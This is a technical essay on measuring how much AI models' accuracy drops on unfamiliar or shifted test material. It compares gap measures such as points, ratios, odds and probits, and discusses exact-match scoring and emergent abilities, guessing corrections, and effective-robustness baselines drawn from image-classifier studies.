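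In a fair search, the tester gives each model the same budget for trying settings and uses spare items of both kinds. Tuning only on standard items is likely to raise the standard score more than the other score and widen the gap. The tester should then use each model's chosen settings for both tests.

Reasoning effort is hard to hold fixed under either approach, because "high" need not mean the same amount of reasoning in two releases. The choice of effort level can decide a ranking. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads one index of model ability at maximum effort but only ties with its rivals one level down. Matching models by cost is also difficult, because a higher effort level can cost less. Astra's Standard run cost about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at maximum. Measuring the gap at several effort levels and checking whether the trend holds at all of them is safer.

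Testers who can afford it should measure the gap twice, once with the same prompts, tools and reasoning effort for every model, and once with each model's own best settings. If the gap narrows only in the second test, the narrowing may come from the better settings rather than the models.

### When the old model is no longer available

Developers withdraw old models, often before anyone has tested them under the new conditions. The simplest solution is to run the new model under the old protocol, which requires the original prompts, settings and harness code. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and a configuration for each model, so others can at least repeat its procedure on the public games.

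A tester can also apply a new scoring method to an old model's saved responses, which solves the extraction problem. But the tester can't use them to find out what the model would have done with a different prompt or a better memory. ARC Prize publishes model outputs for its two earlier benchmarks and game replays for ARC-AGI-3.

If the old protocol is lost as well, the tester may be able to estimate how much the change in conditions matters by taking an open model that still runs and testing it under both the new protocol and an approximate reconstruction of the old one. The open model should be about as capable as the withdrawn one, because Hu and Frank's results suggest that testing a strong model would underestimate the effect on a weak one. If the old protocol can't be reconstructed even approximately, the old and new gaps belong in separate series, and joining them into one trend would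 be a guess.

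## Choosing a scale for the gap: points, proportions, error ratios or odds

Each model has a standard score and a shifted score, and the tester has to combine the two into one measure of the gap. Different ways of combining them can give opposite trends. In an invented example, three generations of a model score 60%, 80% and 95% on the standard test and 40%, 64% and 89.4% on the shifted test. In the formulas, s is standard accuracy and t is shifted accuracy, both written as fractions (0.6 for 60%).

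| Measure | Formula | 60% and 40% | 80% and 64% | 95% and 89.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | s − t | 20 points | 16 points | 5.6 points |
| Relative gap | (s − t) / s | 33% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Error ratio | (1 − t) / (1 − s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Odds ratio | [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)] | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The gap shrinks in points and as a proportion, grows as an error ratio and stays the same as an odds ratio, and each result is the correct answer to a different question.

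The absolute gap measures extra failures. Replacing 1,000 familiar tasks with 1,000 unfamiliar ones adds 200 failures for the first generation and 56 for the third. The relative gap is the share of its standard score that a model loses on unfamiliar tasks, so a buyer can use it to decide how far to lower a published score.

The error ratio matters to someone who has planned for the standard error rate. A company using the third-generation model might hire enough staff to correct 50 mistakes per 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are unfamiliar, the staff will face 106. With the first generation, the company would have planned for 400 mistakes and faced 600. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes, but the company underestimates them by a larger proportion.

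The odds are the number of correct answers for every wrong one. They are 4 at 80% accuracy and about 1.78 at 64%, a ratio of 2.25. The natural logarithm of the odds is the *logit*, so an odds ratio of 2.25 is a difference of 0.81 in logits. A simple model from educational testing treats the logit as a person's ability minus the difficulty of the question. If unfamiliarity adds 0.81 to the difficulty of every question, and newer models differ only in being more able, the result is the scores in the table. On this view, the third generation is much more capable than the first, but unfamiliar material handicaps both equally.

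### The probit, and how far a scale can be trusted

Miller and colleagues compared their image models using the *probit*, a close relative of the logit. It converts an accuracy into a position on the normal (bell) curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Like the logit, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies have little room to move. Both transformations made the relationship between standard and shifted scores much closer to a straight line.

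However, the logit and probit scales can disagree near 0% and 100%. In the invented example, the difference in probits falls from 0.51 to 0.48 to 0.40, although the odds ratio doesn't change. The opposite happens in an example from *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014), in which 80% of one group and 63% of another pass a test. With a lower pass mark, 95% and 87% pass. The gap in points halves and the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, though nobody's ability has changed. The difference in probits stays at about 0.5, because Scanlan assumed normally distributed scores, but the odds ratio rises from 2.3 to 2.8. Near 100%, a modest change on only one of these two scales is therefore weak evidence that the gap has changed.

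Statisticians call a change in the gap between generations an interaction. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if it disappears on some other scale, as it does here on the logit scale. They warn against choosing a scale that is hard to interpret just to make an interaction disappear, and they think the choice will often depend on the purpose. In a study they use as an example, smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the product of the two effects and close to what adding them predicts. The additive scale was the useful one for deciding whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, because it shows how many extra people fall ill.

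### Real models on all four measures

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) extended the GSM-Symbolic method to nine languages, with five new versions of each of 248 school maths problems. Its hardest variant changes the names and numbers and adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an uncle's apples in a problem about duck eggs. The extra sentence may make a problem harder even for a model that is used to such problems, so the gap may not be purely a failure to generalize. The paper reports relative gaps, but it also gives the accuracies needed to calculate the other measures.

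| Model | Original and changed problems | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.4%, 68.3% | 15.1 | 18% | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4%, 70.1% | 15.3 | 18% | 2.05 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.2%, 82.3% | 6.9 | 8% | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0%, 34.4% | 27.6 | 45% | 1.73 | 3.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6%, 54.6% | 17.0 | 24% | 1.60 | 2.10 |
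| Gemma 3 12B | 66.3%, 49.4% | 16.9 | 25% | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.9%, 32.1% | 16.8 | 34% | 1.33 | 2.02 |

The gap did not narrow between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, but it narrowed on every measure from 2.5 to 3.0. Some of that improvement may come from reasoning, because Xu and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could but had to use the lowest setting for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which doesn't allow it to be turned off. The comparison between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 avoids this problem because neither model used a reasoning mode. Both have 27 billion parameters, and the gap also narrowed on all four measures.

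Model size had a less consistent effect. From the 4-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the absolute gap stayed at about 17 points, the relative gap fell, the error ratio rose and the odds ratio hardly changed, much as in the invented example. The paper claims that the drop gets worse with size in this family, but its own accuracies give the larger model a smaller relative gap. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, the larger model had the smaller gap on all four measures, with an odds ratio of 1.59, compared with 1.85 for the smaller model.

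The choice of measure matters more for another pair, Qwen 3 32B and the newer Qwen 3.5 27B, which Xu and colleagues cite as more robust. On the hardest variant in the five languages with less training data, such as Igbo and Yoruba, the relative gap fell from 29% to 16%. But the absolute gap grew from 10.2 to 11.2 points, and the odds ratio barely changed (1.64 and 1.65). In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the gap grew on all four measures. The newer model is far more accurate in the five languages, where its accuracy on the changed problems rose from 24% to 60%, but there is little evidence that it is more robust to the changes themselves.

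Averaging over languages can also distort results on a nonlinear scale such as the logit. Calculating an odds ratio for each language and then taking the geometric mean gives about 2.9, 2.6 and 2.9 for the three sizes of Gemma 3. These values are higher than those in the table but also show no trend.

### Ceilings and floors

Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a model that scores 95% on the shifted test can have a gap of at most 5 points. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, worked out such limits for differences between rich and poor. If vaccination coverage averages 90% across two groups of equal size, the groups can differ by at most 20 points. The third invented generation averages 92.2% over its two tests, so by the same calculation its gap could not exceed 15.6 points, which is less than the first generation's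 gap of 20 points.

Houweling and colleagues suggest asking whether the group with the smaller gap could have had a gap as large as the other group's, given its overall level. If not, comparing the two gaps directly may not mean much. But gaps can also differ widely at the same overall level. In both Malawi and Peru, about 55% of births had professional care, yet the gap between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in one country and 60 in the other.

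Ratios have a different problem near the ceiling, because they depend on a handful of errors. Gemini 3.0 Flash got 3 of the 248 original English problems wrong, and its error ratio in English was about 5.5. One more mistake would have lowered the ratio to 4.2. A few wrong answer keys would also put the real ceiling below 100%.

At the low end of the scale, a model with almost no correct answers can lose only a few points. In Twi, a Ghanaian language, the smallest Gemma 3 model fell from 4.4% to 1.0% and the largest from 18.1% to 9.4%. The smallest model has the smaller absolute gap, 3.4 points against 8.7, but it lost 77% of its score, while the largest lost 48%.

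This floor also limits an early study of whether larger models have a smaller gap. In *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022) gave models up to ten worked examples and asked them to translate questions or commands into a formal language. Each dataset had two parts that combined familiar elements differently. The worked examples came from the same part as the question for the standard score and from the other part for the shifted score. The researchers averaged over both parts, so a difference in difficulty between the parts should largely cancel out.

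On GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, the relative gap was smaller for larger models in all four families. The paper describes this as a general trend, but only OpenAI's two Codex models scored above 1% on its other two datasets, CFQ (database questions) and SCAN (the commands that Lake and Baroni devised), so those datasets can't show a trend across families. On SCAN, the larger Codex model got 16% of the shifted commands right and the smaller one 2%, with similar relative gaps, so the larger model's absolute gap must have been about eight times as big. Measured in points, the larger model would look much worse at generalizing, although it solved eight times as many of the shifted commands.

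### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing, not zero. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, so the fraction it knows is:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

In one of the datasets that Miller and colleagues used, the task is to tell whether an image of tissue contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Models with 95% accuracy on the standard test scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The worst of them seem to have lost 47% of their accuracy. If scores are rescaled so that guessing gets 0% and perfect accuracy gets 100%, these models fall from 90% to about 0%, which means they lost nearly all their accuracy above chance.

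Correcting for guessing can reverse the trend in the odds ratio. Suppose both tests have four options per question, an old model scores 40% and 32.5%, and a new one scores 85% and 77.5%. The odds ratio rises from 1.38 to 1.65. The corrected scores are 20% and 10% for the old model and 80% and 70% for the new one, so the corrected odds ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.71. The correction can't reverse the trend in the error ratio, which it doesn't affect, or in the absolute gap, which it multiplies by the same factor for every model.

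If the standard test is multiple choice and the other test is not, guessing can create a gap that shrinks as models improve. Suppose the standard test has four options per question. A model that knows 60% of the answers on both tests and guesses the rest scores 70% on the standard test and 60% on the other. Its successor knows 90% and scores 92.5% and 90%. The gap falls from 10 points to 2.5, but both gaps come entirely from guessing.

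The formula assumes that a model that can't solve a question picks evenly among the options. A plausible wrong option can push a model's accuracy below chance, which makes the corrected score negative. Tests that require a written number, such as MGSM-Pro, mostly avoid this problem.

### Which measures to report

For a claim that newer models' scores drop less on unfamiliar material, the absolute gap suits readers who want to count failures, and the relative gap suits readers who want to discount a published score. The error ratio suits a claim about how much the standard test understates the error rate.

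A claim that newer models generalize better than their standard accuracy predicts needs a scale on which the gap doesn't shrink just because scores rise. The odds ratio and the difference in probits come closest, but a constant odds ratio is only a default assumption. The odds ratio rose from 1.65 for AlexNet to 1.87 for PNASNet while the absolute gap narrowed, even though both image models scored close to the general trend. A line fitted to many models is a better baseline.

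Testers should report the accuracies themselves and at least two measures of the gap, ideally the absolute gap and the odds ratio. With a single measure, it is too easy to mistake a change in overall accuracy for a change in generalization, even if everyone uses the same one. For example, Scanlan describes how US health statisticians recommended measuring all disparities in terms of bad outcomes, for consistency. In his view, this replaced a measure that tended to show health care disparities shrinking with one that tended to show them growing.

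Even when the measures show a change in the same direction, they can give different sizes for it. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model that searches for restatements of a maths problem. The version trained on text produced in the same way as the benchmark led by 45.3 points on the benchmark, but by only 9.7 points on real problems printed in two languages. Its lead was about 80% smaller on the real problems when measured in points or logits, but about 60% smaller when measured by the share of errors removed.

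If a new model scores higher than the old one on the shifted test and no higher on the standard test, its gap is smaller on all four measures. Two models with equal standard accuracy therefore rank the same way by gap on all four.

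## All-or-nothing scoring and gaps that close suddenly

All four measures of the gap are calculated from accuracy, which depends on what counts as a correct answer. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. A model that gets only the last of 20 steps wrong scores zero, the same as a model that can't start the problem. This rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump in accuracy, which comes later on the test that needs longer answers.

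If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, it gets a k-step answer right with probability p^k. Suppose the standard test needs 5 steps, the shifted test needs 20, and each of four successive generations has the same p on both tests.

| Accuracy per step | Standard test, 5 steps | Shifted test, 20 steps | Gap before rounding the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
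| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% | 31.6 points |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 46.9 points |
| 97% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 31.5 points |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 13.3 points |

The gap widens and then closes, although each generation has the same accuracy per step on both tests. Between the second and third generations, accuracy per step rises by 7 points and the shifted score rises by 42. The gap peaks at about 47 points, when accuracy per step is about 91%. Someone who tested only the last three generations would see the gap shrink each time and might attribute this to better generalization.

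Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. The odds ratio falls from 42 to 4.3 over the four generations, while the error ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.7. In every generation, the shifted accuracy equals the standard accuracy raised to the fourth power, because the shifted test needs four times as many steps.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. A reasoning model may correct a wrong step, which makes long answers more reliable than the formula predicts. Problems also vary in difficulty. If a model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, it gets 90% of steps right on average. But it solves 51% of the 20-step problems instead of the 12% the formula predicts, and the gap is 16 points instead of 47.

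### The argument that sudden abilities come from the scoring

Researchers first debated this effect in connection with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

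Their argument starts with tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The probability of choosing the right token tends to rise smoothly with model size. An exact-match score requires every token to be right, so for long answers it stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong tokens changes steadily. They treat errors on different tokens as independent, which they acknowledge is false but use as an approximation.

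"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger. The improvement looked gradual when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Since the outputs were identical, only the scoring can explain the different shapes of the two curves, though four models don't show either curve in much detail.

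Small test sets make improvement look even more sudden. The first generation in the table solves 1.2% of the 20-step problems, so it would score zero on a test of 50 such problems more than half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines claims about models on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks if the model ranks the correct option first. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities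 a model assigns to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better.

Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes a jump created on purpose in small networks trained to reconstruct pictures. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the score counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

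This is strong evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produces every jump, and the paper explicitly says that language models may still have emergent abilities. The paper also compares models of different sizes, not successive releases. Its arithmetic results matter most when the two tests being compared have answers of different lengths, because the same scoring effect can then open and close a gap between them.

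### A Korean test with up to seven steps

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) reports a similar jump on HRMCR, a set of automatically generated questions about Korean customs. In one question, someone says on National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after the birthday. It must recall that the holiday falls on 3 October, count back to 1 October, add three days and convert the result to the lunar calendar. Date questions like this one take five steps, and questions about zodiac signs take up to seven.

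Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, by the paper's estimate, scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that. OpenAI's o1 scored highest at 45%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. On the zodiac questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 24 points (56% to 32%). If each of those questions took seven independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from about 85% to 92% would produce that difference.

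Son and colleagues gave GPT-4o each model's responses along with correct step-by-step solutions and asked it to find the first error in each response. They then fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy at each step and used it to predict the accuracy of the top five models. The predictions worked at every step except the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability, so they suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

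That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Accumulating errors should bend the trend a little more at each step, so it's odd that the trend line worked until the second-to-last step and then failed. The paper predicts that splitting the problems into smaller steps would reveal steady progress, but this wasn't tested. With only 50 questions of each type, the test is also too small to show whether the models scoring near zero were already improving.

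### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring does not explain all the jumps. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size.

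On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability still stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this isn't evidence of skill. On a four-option test, a model that always chooses A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without knowing any answers. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model can tell right options from wrong ones.

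Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. A smooth curve can therefore hide a threshold if most of the curve covers models that are only learning to guess more cautiously.

Models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's. This suggests that the threshold on MMLU is not the point at which models learn to handle multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues think MMLU's exam questions are harder.

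Their results don't settle the question for multi-step answers, because they never gave partial credit on GSM8K. The step formula predicts a threshold in exact-match scores on that test. A tester also can't easily use the threshold of 2.2 to compare commercial releases, since losses aren't comparable between models that were trained on different text or that split text into tokens differently. An ability can also appear earlier if a developer trains on the task, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so a threshold may not reflect general progress.

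### Luck in training

A commercial release usually comes from one main training run, and a second run with the same design and data might have turned out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size they used 200 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

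At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that solved at least a fifth of the longer sums mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

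The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer, so the cutoff between right and wrong cannot be the only cause. However, this score depends only on the worst token, which makes it closer to exact match than an average over all tokens would be.

A grammar experiment gives clearer evidence of all-or-nothing generalization. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a rule based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. Test sentences then showed which rule each model had learned. Among the six-layer models, most seeds scored 100% on these sentences and some scored 0%. Partial credit would not remove this difference, because the models had learned different rules.

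The researchers also replaced the final layers of small Qwen2.5 models with random weights and retrained the models on news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's 80 runs again fell into separate groups, even under a continuous score. But the groups differed mainly in whether the runs answered in the right format at all, so this is weak evidence of differences in knowledge.

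Nobody has repeated the training of a leading commercial model hundreds of times, so it's unclear how much luck affects the outcome. Barez and colleagues describe a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. A gap that closes suddenly in one release might have stayed open if the same training had been run again.

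Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that curves alone can't settle whether an ability is emergent. They would count it as emergent if researchers found a new internal mechanism that explained it, but most claimed cases haven't been checked for one. A tester without access to a model's internals can still find out whether scoring explains a change in the gap.

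### Giving partial credit

The most direct check is to report accuracy per step alongside exact match. The tester counts the steps each model attempts, up to and including its first error, and divides the number of correct steps by that count. Later steps don't count because they start from a wrong result. In the example with 90% accuracy per step, 100 standard problems would yield about 410 attempted steps and 41 errors, and 100 shifted problems about 878 steps and 88 errors. The error rate is 10% on both tests, even though the exact-match gap is 47 points.

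If per-step accuracy is the same on both tests in every generation, the gap comes from answer length. If per-step accuracy was lower on the shifted test in older models and has gradually caught up, generalization has improved, and exact-match scoring made the gradual improvement look sudden.

Edit distance is an alternative that takes less work when a test has no step-by-step solutions, but testers should divide it by answer length. If 10% of tokens are wrong, a 5-token answer has 0.5 errors on average and a 20-token answer has two. Testers should also check how much credit a simple guess would earn, since a wrong sum may share most of its digits with the right one.

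Matching the length of answers, as GSM1k does, avoids much of this work. If longer answers are the intended shift, the tester can include several lengths on each test and compare the models at each length, or use the formula as a rough baseline. A model that solves 85.9% of 5-step problems should solve about 54% of 20-step problems. If it solves only 40%, its accuracy per step has fallen from 97% to about 95.5%, assuming the formula holds. That assumption can fail badly. In the mixed-difficulty example, the formula would give 92% per step on the short problems and 97% on the long ones, although the model is equally reliable on both.

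Exact match remains the right score when only a fully correct answer is useful, as in a tax calculation, where one wrong step gives the wrong tax. At 97% accuracy per step, a user who needs 20 steps still gets a wrong answer 46% of the time, and partial credit would make the model look much more dependable than it is. For that user, the rise in exact match from 12% to 54% between generations is a large practical improvement, even if it is no evidence about generalization.

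### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many continuous scores need the probabilities a model assigns to each token or option, and some developers don't disclose them. Edit distance needs only the text of the answers. So does the method used for HRMCR, in which a second model compares each response with a correct solution and finds the first error. People should check a sample of the second model's decisions for every generation, since a newer model's style may make errors easier or harder to spot.

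On multiple-choice tests, a tester can estimate the probability that the model picks each option by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Repetition also helps with long answers that a weak model almost never gets right. The first generation in the table would need about 87 attempts on average to solve a 20-step problem, so the tester would learn very little from ten attempts per problem unless the test had many problems.

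Intermediate steps are also harder to score when the developer hides a reasoning model's working. The tester can ask for intermediate results as part of the answer, but this may change how the model solves the problem, so it helps to run the test with and without that request. If exact-match accuracy changes noticeably, the step scores measure performance on a different task from the original.

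## Comparing models at equal standard accuracy

A constant odds ratio is only a guess about how a model's score on the shifted test should rise with its score on the standard test. Researchers can instead measure this relationship by running many models on both tests.

The method has four steps:

1. Collect reference models that nobody trained specially to cope with the shift, with standard scores spread over a wide range.
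2. Run them on both tests and plot each model as a point, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, both converted to logits or probits.
3. Fit a straight line through the points. This *baseline line* gives an expected shifted accuracy for every standard accuracy.
4. Run the new model on both tests and measure how far it lies above or below the line.

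Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, write the line as a formula:

β(s) = σ(w · logit(s) + b)

Here s is standard accuracy, w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and σ turns a logit back into an accuracy. (The paper misprints the logit, which should be ln(s / (1 − s)).) If t is the model's actual shifted accuracy, its effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, is

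ρ = t − β(s)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. Taori and colleagues pair this with *relative robustness*, which compares a model trained with some special technique to the same model without it:

τ = t(with the technique) − t(without it)

The two numbers can have opposite signs, as they did for the classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. Singh and colleagues therefore credit a technique with an improvement only if both numbers are positive. In a comparison of generations, the predecessor replaces the untreated model, so relative robustness is the rise in shifted accuracy.

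### A worked example

Suppose the baseline gives a model's expected shifted odds as its standard odds divided by 2.25, which is a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.81 on logit axes. An older model with 80% standard accuracy and 64% shifted accuracy lies on this line. Its successor scores 95% on the standard test, which is odds of 19. Its expected shifted odds are therefore 19 / 2.25 = 8.44, or an accuracy of 89.4%. If it actually scores 92% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

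The gap has fallen from 16 points to 3. An equally accurate successor on the line would have had a gap of 5.6 points, so higher standard accuracy accounts for 10.4 of the 13 points. Only the other 2.6 points are evidence that the new model generalizes better than expected. Its relative robustness is 28 points, but an equally accurate successor on the line would have had nearly all of that too.

An effective robustness of 2.6 points removes a larger share of errors at high accuracy than at low accuracy. Here it cuts the expected error rate from 10.6% to 8.0%, a reduction of about a quarter. For a model with 80% on the standard test, the same 2.6 points would cut it from 36% to 33.4%, or by 7%. Testers comparing effective robustness across generations should also report the distance from the line in logits, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

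The same arithmetic applies to real releases. Xu and colleagues call Gemini 3.0 Flash more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash because its relative drop was smaller. On their hardest variant, the absolute gap narrowed by 8.4 points, from 15.3 to 6.9. The newer model scored 89.2% on the original problems, so with its predecessor's odds ratio of 2.49 it would have scored 76.8% on the changed ones. It scored 82.3%, so higher accuracy on the original problems doesn't explain about 5.5 of the 8.4 points. One older model is a weak baseline, though, and using Gemini 2.0 Flash's odds ratio instead gives 4.3 points. Both figures also include the effect of the newer model's reasoning, which Xu and colleagues couldn't switch off.

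The baseline can be a curve. In the earlier example of a 5-step test and a 20-step test, all four generations lie on one curve, because shifted accuracy is the fourth power of standard accuracy. With that curve as the baseline, effective robustness is zero in every generation, even though the gap widens to 47 points and then narrows to 13. A straight line on logit axes would fit those points badly, so testers should look at the plot before choosing a formula.

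### How researchers found the pattern

The method grew out of a worry that newer models owed much of their lead to tuning against the test pictures, since by 2018 researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same pictures for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by making a new test for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of networks, but newer models with higher original scores had smaller drops, when the worry implied they would have larger ones.

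The 2019 study by Recht and colleagues covered more models and added ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two team members followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they built the 10,000-picture replication now known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

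If years of tuning had caused the drops, each further point on the old test should have brought less and less on the new one. Instead, each point brought about 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on ImageNetV2, and the models kept almost the same order. The fitted line for CIFAR-10, on ordinary percentage axes, is

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A slope above 1 makes the gap shrink as models improve. One method from before the era of convolutional networks scored 85.6% and 73.1% on the two CIFAR-10 tests, and the best network of 2018 scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The gap fell by 9.6 points, from 12.5 to 2.9, but the fitted line alone predicts a fall of 8.8. Someone who plotted only the gap would have seen a large improvement in generalization, though only 0.8 points of it went beyond the usual trend.

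The size of the drop depended heavily on how the team picked pictures. Paid workers looked at grids of candidates and selected those that showed a given object. The team used these selections to build three ImageNet tests, all with correctly labelled pictures.

| Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
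| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Models lay close to a straight line on all three tests. A single model's gap can therefore reflect the choice of pictures as much as the model itself. Its distance from the line is easier to interpret, because the reference models were tested on the same pictures.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the points form a line. Suppose every picture has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal curve and the chance follows the matching probit formula, then

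probit(accuracy) = (skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + spread²)

where spread is the standard deviation of the difficulties. On each test, the probit of accuracy rises in a straight line with skill, so the probits on two tests also form a straight line when plotted against each other. If the spread is 1 on both tests and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average, the line drops by 0.35 probits, and a classifier with 84% on the old test should get about 74% on the new one. The authors stress that this isn't meant as the true explanation. It does show that a mere change in difficulty can produce a large gap and a near-perfect line.

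### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern on other kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 trained models. The models included modern transformers and old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. The table shows how well a straight line on probit axes fitted the results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

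| Skill | What changes in the shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects (ImageNet) | replicated test, ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Recognizing objects (CIFAR-10) | a later replication, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Classifying satellite images | later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Estimating an object's position | lighting and surface textures | 39 | 0.975 |
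| Identifying animals, pretrained on ImageNet | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Identifying animals, no pretraining | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Old and new methods usually fell on the same line. On the animal photographs, however, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on those photographs. This exception matters for comparing generations, because whether a model is "better than expected" depends on which models the expectation is based on.

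Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 standard ImageNet models and then measured how far the others in their collection of 204 lay from it. New network designs, from AlexNet onwards, raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 without moving models off the line. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and they were only slightly above the line. Among the more accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above it, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. A network trained on 300 million Google pictures was 1.1 points above it, so its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

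Training on more data of the same kind changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested this by training some networks on as little as a thirty-second of the ImageNet training pictures, and others on as few as 125 of the 1,000 categories. They suspect that the variety or quality of the labels matters, but point out that extra data might start to help only once a dataset is larger than ImageNet.

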